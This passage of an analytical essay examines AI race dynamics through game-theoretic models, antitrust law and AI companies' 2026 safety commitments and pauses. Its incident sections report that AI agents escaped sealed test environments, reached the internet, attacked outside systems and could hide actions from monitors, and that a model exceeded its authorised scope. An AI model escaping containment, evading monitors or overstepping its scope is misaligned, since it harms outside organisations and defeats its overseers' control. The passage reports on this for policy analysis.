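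With these profits, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lone racer creates less than a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster. A company that cared only about profit and expected a risk of 10 or 25 per cent, as some AI leaders do, would therefore be in one. But its leaders may also care about the people who would die. If they counted a disaster as a loss of 220 instead of zero, they would prefer to hold back if their rival did too, at any risk above 10 per cent. So which game the companies are playing depends on both how likely their leaders think a disaster is and how much they care about the harm to everyone else.

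*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma view, which it attributes to people who favour racing towards AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking. The paper argues that these people overestimate the gains from racing and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The tables above leave out that effect because they treat B's choice as fixed while A decides.

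### Racing to the precipice

Real companies can take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a matter of degree. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

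A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, because it must make up the difference in capability. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. If it concedes, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It will overtake if

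*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The leader knows these odds and accepts them. If it raised its safety level to 0.7 in the second case, its rival would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 60 per cent, so the leader could honestly defend the 40 per cent risk as a way to prevent a larger one.

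Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

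| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing has only a small chance of changing the result by being less careful, while a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that it must be less careful to win. In this model, ignorance is always safest, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. If μ and the enmity are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67 per cent risk when each also knows the other's.

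More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them to reduce enmity.

Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each team's expected payoff. In the table's case of two teams that know everything, that payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

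The result for enmity counts against premise 3. A person who believes that a disaster would kill everyone should think a rival's success much better than a disaster, so *e* should be close to 0. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of only 0.1 is enough for complete safety. People who fear extinction should therefore race dangerously only if they are almost level, or if they think a rival's success would be nearly as bad as extinction. Some may think it would be, particularly those who expect a rival to use a working AI to seize power. The model doesn't cover distrust of a rival's safety work, because in it every team knows how careful the others are.

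The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others, that teams cannot make agreements, and that only the first AI can do harm. The finding about information depends on the first two assumptions and concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is. An inspector would instead tell a team whether its rival has slowed down, which a team in the model could not use because it cannot respond.

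### When rivals can respond

In their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield called the race a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain from cooperating but each believes it would gain more by defecting. Whether companies can escape it depends partly on how well they can observe one another and how quickly they can react.

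*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players in a game chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players had less at stake than a company would, but the result suggests that restraint would be hardest to get from the companies just behind the leader.

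*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI has moved ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

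The firms' choice depends on the disaster rate they would face in a race. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, and both prefer to race because racing raises their profits faster than the danger reduces their expected profits. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

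In the middle range, the firms can keep pacing if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other breaks away. They don't need a contract or a regulator, but each must be able to see the other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, so pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by having outside evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would accept them too.

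This conclusion differs from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* because the two models are about different information. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a company to cut corners, but the company can slow down safely in some cases if it knows that the rival has slowed down. Evaluators would probably reveal both kinds of information. They could do the most good by confirming how fast a company is moving while keeping the details of its capabilities private, as far as the two can be separated.

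Visibility may also not be enough if the companies do not trust one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and suspects that the rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. At a middling level of trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither wants to go first. Stopping immediately becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

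Regulation does not always help in these models. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) describes a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but may suffer a setback that destroys their own gains. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the chance of a setback is below one third, two unsafe developers earn more per round than two safe ones, so a rule requiring caution makes both worse off. Between one third and two thirds, both would be better off safe, but each is still tempted to be unsafe, so a rule helps them. Above two thirds, neither would gain by being unsafe against a safe rival.

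The range in which regulation does harm depends on the assumption that unsafe developers bear the setback themselves. That assumption is reasonable for a company whose product might fail, but not for a catastrophe that also kills people who had no share in the profits. In that case, a rule can be worth having even when both developers would prefer to go without it.

### Claims that nobody can stop alone

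Several company leaders describe their position as a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes a more formal version from Anthropic. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and could let the least cautious developers catch up.

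Some employees of AI developers, not just chief executives, want a joint slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety all signed the July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who also signed, compared the expected explosion in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as Axios reports, and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

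These statements fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as they fit a stag hunt. In both of the tables at the start, a company benefits when its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do. A company that intended to race would therefore have reason to say it would stop if the others did. Agreeing to let outsiders check whether it has stopped is better evidence, because a company planning to cheat would have something to lose by agreeing.

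The claim that nobody can stop alone combines two claims. The first is that a chief executive who stopped would lose the job or the company, which Russell says the executives have told him. The second is that stopping would achieve nothing because rivals would continue, and this could be true even if a company were free to stop.

### David Sacks's reply

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier". The next day, David Sacks told Amodei and Altman in a post that they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was previously the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his post at length.

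In the full post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks adds that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and claim their lead is growing. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they wanted regulation to protect their position, and argued that fear of lawsuits and of losing customers already gave them good business reasons to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarises his view as a preference for product liability over official approval.

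Sacks is right that no law requires a company to build its next model as fast as it can. It is harder to say whether one company would reduce the total risk by slowing down alone. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a leader that commits itself to complete safety, but the rules of their model imply what would happen. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader would lose to the second team, which would have a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall from 70 to about 30 per cent, because the second team would not have to give up as much safety to win.

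The result changes if a third team is just behind the second. If it trails by 0.05 and the leader drops out, the other two race each other, the winner's safety level is only 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95 per cent. A large lead can also make stopping dangerous. With only two teams and a lead of 0.6, a leader that keeps racing creates a 40 per cent risk. If it commits to complete safety, the second team has to cut more corners to catch up, and the risk rises to about 60 per cent.

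Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect for three hypothetical companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on stronger models. The estimate covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best scientists in every field. In Gan's main scenario, the companies devote half their computing power to research, get through this period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limited research at all three companies to the level that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

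If one company follows the rule alone, the other two slow down only a little, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57 per cent. A rule for all three removes 69 points. If the numbers were right, an 18-point reduction would be a great achievement, and it contradicts the claim that stopping alone does nothing. But no reactor regulator would accept the risk that remains.

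Gan attributes the difference to each company receiving all the benefit of its own speed but counting only a third of the danger it adds. At the speed of the race, another month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, which is also the reduction a racing company would require before accepting the delay. About 7.5 of those points are required because arriving a month earlier improves a company's chance of winning commercial leadership. Under a common rule, a reduction of only 0.25 points would justify another month, because no company would lose its place by waiting.

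The numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. With an initial risk of 25 per cent, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent. But if the initial risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition in the model produces the assumed speed. Surveys of researchers found a risk of 5 to 10 per cent, which is in that range, so the calculation applies mainly to the danger as the more worried company leaders see it.

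Sacks's claim of a duopoly matters more to his case than his point about permission. If Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead and both slow down, they can be careful without losing their lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower that is 0.5 behind two completely safe leaders would rather concede than overtake them if the enmity is 0.5. But this works only if the followers are that far behind and don't catch up while the leaders wait. Sacks himself thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement.

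His appeal to business incentives works better for small disasters than for large ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public discovers which developers ignored safety and refuses to use their products. This makes cutting corners less profitable, as would liability for a cyberattack. But a company cannot lose more in a lawsuit than it owns, and the companies in Gan's model race even though they already stand to lose everything in a catastrophe.

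### Antitrust law and an agreement to slow down

Sacks gave the two companies conflicting instructions. He said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but also told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". American law treats an agreement between competitors very differently from a decision each makes alone.

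Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explained in March 2026, courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without considering the justification. Felstead puts agreements to limit output in the same group. A promise by rival AI companies not to develop or release certain models could look like an agreement to limit output.

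The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. In the scheme Felstead considers most developed, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other companies stop developing similar models until it is safe to resume. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict what its rivals can sell.

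To work, a pause would need clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these are evidence of an agreement that could violate antitrust law. A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company could spend years finding out, and it would risk having to pay triple damages.

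Antitrust law leaves plenty of room for less ambitious cooperation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to stop Chinese competitors copying their models. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint work on standards, and distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei asked for antitrust waivers, while Altman saw no need to wait for one before starting work on independent evaluation and shared safety standards.

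Altman's view is convincing as far as evaluation goes, because a company can admit inspectors and publish what they find without promising its rivals anything. If the companies are in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, that might be enough for each to pace itself while it sees the others doing the same, although a court could still infer an agreement if they had arranged this among themselves. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma that mutual observation cannot solve, they need enforceable commitments, which antitrust law makes hazardous.

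The government could remove much of the uncertainty. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration among competitors. The Mercatus Center welcomed the inquiry, arguing that collaboration can strengthen competition. Felstead wants the guidance to specify when a court should weigh the merits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. He opposes a general exemption, which could become cover for ordinary collusion.

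He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But he does not expect Congress to pass one soon. Under either remedy, the state would have to act before the companies could hold one another back, though it might only need to permit an agreement, which is much less than premise 4 requires.

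## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Antitrust law limits what competing companies may promise one another, but each can still make promises to a government or the public. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023. If premise 3 is right and a race keeps developers from restraining themselves, we would expect them to have kept the promises that required little of them and weakened the ones that would slow them down.

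### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. These included letting outsiders test their models for dangers before release, protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing what their models can and cannot do. None of the commitments required a company to slow down development. Nine more companies joined over the following year, with Apple the last.

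At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own level and could revise its framework later, so it could escape the promise without openly breaking it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's disclosures against a rubric based on the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

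Some of the companies that race hardest therefore had the best scores, which suggests that competition does not make every promise worthless. This does not contradict premise 3, because these promises hardly affected a company's speed. The scores also depend on how much a company publishes. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments were often too vague to show what would count as keeping them, and that the White House created no way to monitor the companies. More than two years after the first commitments, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done to meet them.

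The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in large AI experiments in 2023, and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. According to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), an independent panel of experts assigns the grades with the help of a survey, which five leading companies answered for the first time for the previous edition. The table gives each company's overall grades in July 2026 and December 2025, and its July 2026 grades in two areas. "Existential safety" concerns a company's preparation for AI that people might be unable to control.

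| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F |

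Four of the eight companies graded in both editions received a lower grade in July, and only Meta received a higher one. Mistral got an F for its safety framework two years after promising in Seoul to publish one.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. They also involve considerable judgement, and the institute that commissions them has campaigned for a pause. A half-grade change therefore matters less than the specific changes in company policy the reviewers identified.

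### The promise to stop

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These four companies had the highest overall grades. They did comparatively well on testing and disclosure but retreated on the promise that would have hurt them the most, as premise 3 predicts.

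Since April 2025, OpenAI's published safety framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The NRC would not let a reactor run with fewer backup generators because a competitor's reactor had none. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

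Anthropic removed its 2023 pledge to halt development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company's reason, that less cautious rivals would take over, is a serious one, since a leader's exit can make a race more dangerous. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. Pausing is easier for a company with a long lead, so the new policy gives up the commitment in the situation where it would have been hardest to keep and where the public had most reason to want it.

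In November, Amodei (2026) offered a looser assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also wrote that he believed the technology could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that follows the AI companies closely, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had not explained why he would notice if he were wrong. The new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so it is harder for outsiders to check than the old pledge, which they could at least have compared with the company's test results.

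### Pauses after incidents

AI companies stopped work several times in 2026. OpenAI announced one case on 20 July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company had made available to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write better tests.

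A larger pause followed that month's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on the models it planned to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

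The attack was one reason for the August pause. Another was OpenAI's early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework therefore had some effect on what the company did, even though nobody outside the company could enforce it.

OpenAI said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring system increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20 per cent. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must halt the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August.

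The new controls failed within a month. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed research environments. Some succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Even this short pause was useful to people outside the company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

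Independent confirmation came more slowly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

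OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned public release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that drops a release loses sales as well as research time.

Over the summer, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. METR later began investigating the break-ins.

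### Amodei's essay and the promise of evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

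Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His own staff had also been raising concerns about safety. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

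Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Each company would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage urging companies to set voluntary standards while legislation was pending, because laws take time and AI was advancing quickly.

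Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. They could also let rivals see one another's progress, which pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Sam Altman replied the same day that the evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same". His answer is good evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. In the November essay, Amodei explains how he thinks this works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, competition for staff counteracts the pressure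 to move fast. It is less clear that it makes companies keep their promises.

#### Anthropic's evaluators

By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

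Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees receive access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can have information in predefined categories redacted. The Italian report also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, and Accenture would not meet the funding condition.

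#### OpenAI's evaluators

By October, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, the dismissals would make any evaluation less useful, whatever the reason for them, because evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk.

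On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice and sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
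- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI itself describes this as "less expansive" than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

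Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system and may speak only to certain people. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the main purpose of the evaluators in Amodei's proposal. The three dismissed researchers also called the arrangement a retreat.

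The agreements are first pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may yet provide the access Altman promised. But two months after he promised to match Anthropic, OpenAI was offering much less than employee-like access, and Mowshowitz thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully kept its word. He attributes this partly to trade secrets, which even a company with nothing else to hide would want to protect from visitors.

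Even full access would leave some questions open. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings in which a model was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex, particularly when several agents interact. OpenAI's agreements do not include checking whether the company has done what it said it would do, although evaluators can do this more reliably because it requires documents and interviews more than predictions about a model.

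### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

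The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by providing for someone outside each company to check its controls, but it does not say who. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, and leaves the companies to develop standards in regular meetings. The accord does not mention employee-like access or a limit on the pace of development, so a company can comply with it and still do less than Amodei and Altman promised. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which was easier to meet than Altman's earlier pledge. According to Mowshowitz, the company did not mention that pledge.

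The government's position moved back and forth. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials would examine frontier models before release. By the autumn he was praising corporate "self-policing". On 4 October he announced a federal task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

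### A delay without an incident

The strongest evidence against premise 3 came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

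Amodei said the company had not delayed the model because of an incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Many came from the teams that make its models more capable. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei thought this number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

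He called six weeks substantial in a market where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. Outsiders cannot judge how firm the November date had been. Still, the company delayed its most important project without an accident to force it, and after its main rival had resumed training.

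Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes six generations of models for his argument, which would bring the total wait to 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a small first step, though it does set a number that an evaluator could check.

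### How far the restraint went

The table compares the main cases by when the company acted, what it gave up, who outside the company could check, and how long the restraint lasted.

| Case | Before or after an incident | Cost | Outside check | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | after | two weeks of training, delays to research | METR and Redwood investigated the attack | no, the largest run began on 28 August |
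| OpenAI's September pause | after | 11 days of training | METR and Redwood had not verified repairs by 22 October | no, training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic's summer halts | after | several weeks in some training environments | METR investigated the break-ins | the training pause ended after several weeks |
| Anthropic's evaluators | after | staff time, access to internal information | six METR employees, who may publish | yes, work had begun by late November |
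| OpenAI's evaluators | after | the same, with narrower access | four organisations on limited tasks | first agreements are short pilots |
| White House Accord | after | little that companies had not already planned | each company chooses its own auditor | in force, without penalties |
| Anthropic's delay | no incident, according to Amodei | at least six weeks, more than 100 staff moved | mainly the company's own account | yes, as of early December |

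Most of the restraint came after something had gone wrong. This is weak evidence for premise 3, because careful organisations also learn from failures. American reactor operators, for example, founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident. Late restraint is dangerous mainly when the first serious accident may be too large to recover from. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and the companies treated them as warnings.

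None of the completed training pauses is known to have lasted more than several weeks, and Amodei estimates that the leading companies are a few months apart. A company can therefore pause for several weeks and keep its place. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows. The events of 2026 contradict premise 3 if it means that competing companies never hold back. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which competition limits how long a company can hold back, as is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

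Amodei draws a similar conclusion about his own industry. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants regulators to be able to block the training of a model as well as its release. Until they can, the length of any pause will depend on how far ahead a company believes it is. Anthropic's delay would face its hardest test so far if a rival released a much stronger model before January.

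## How states came to license nuclear power, and with what results

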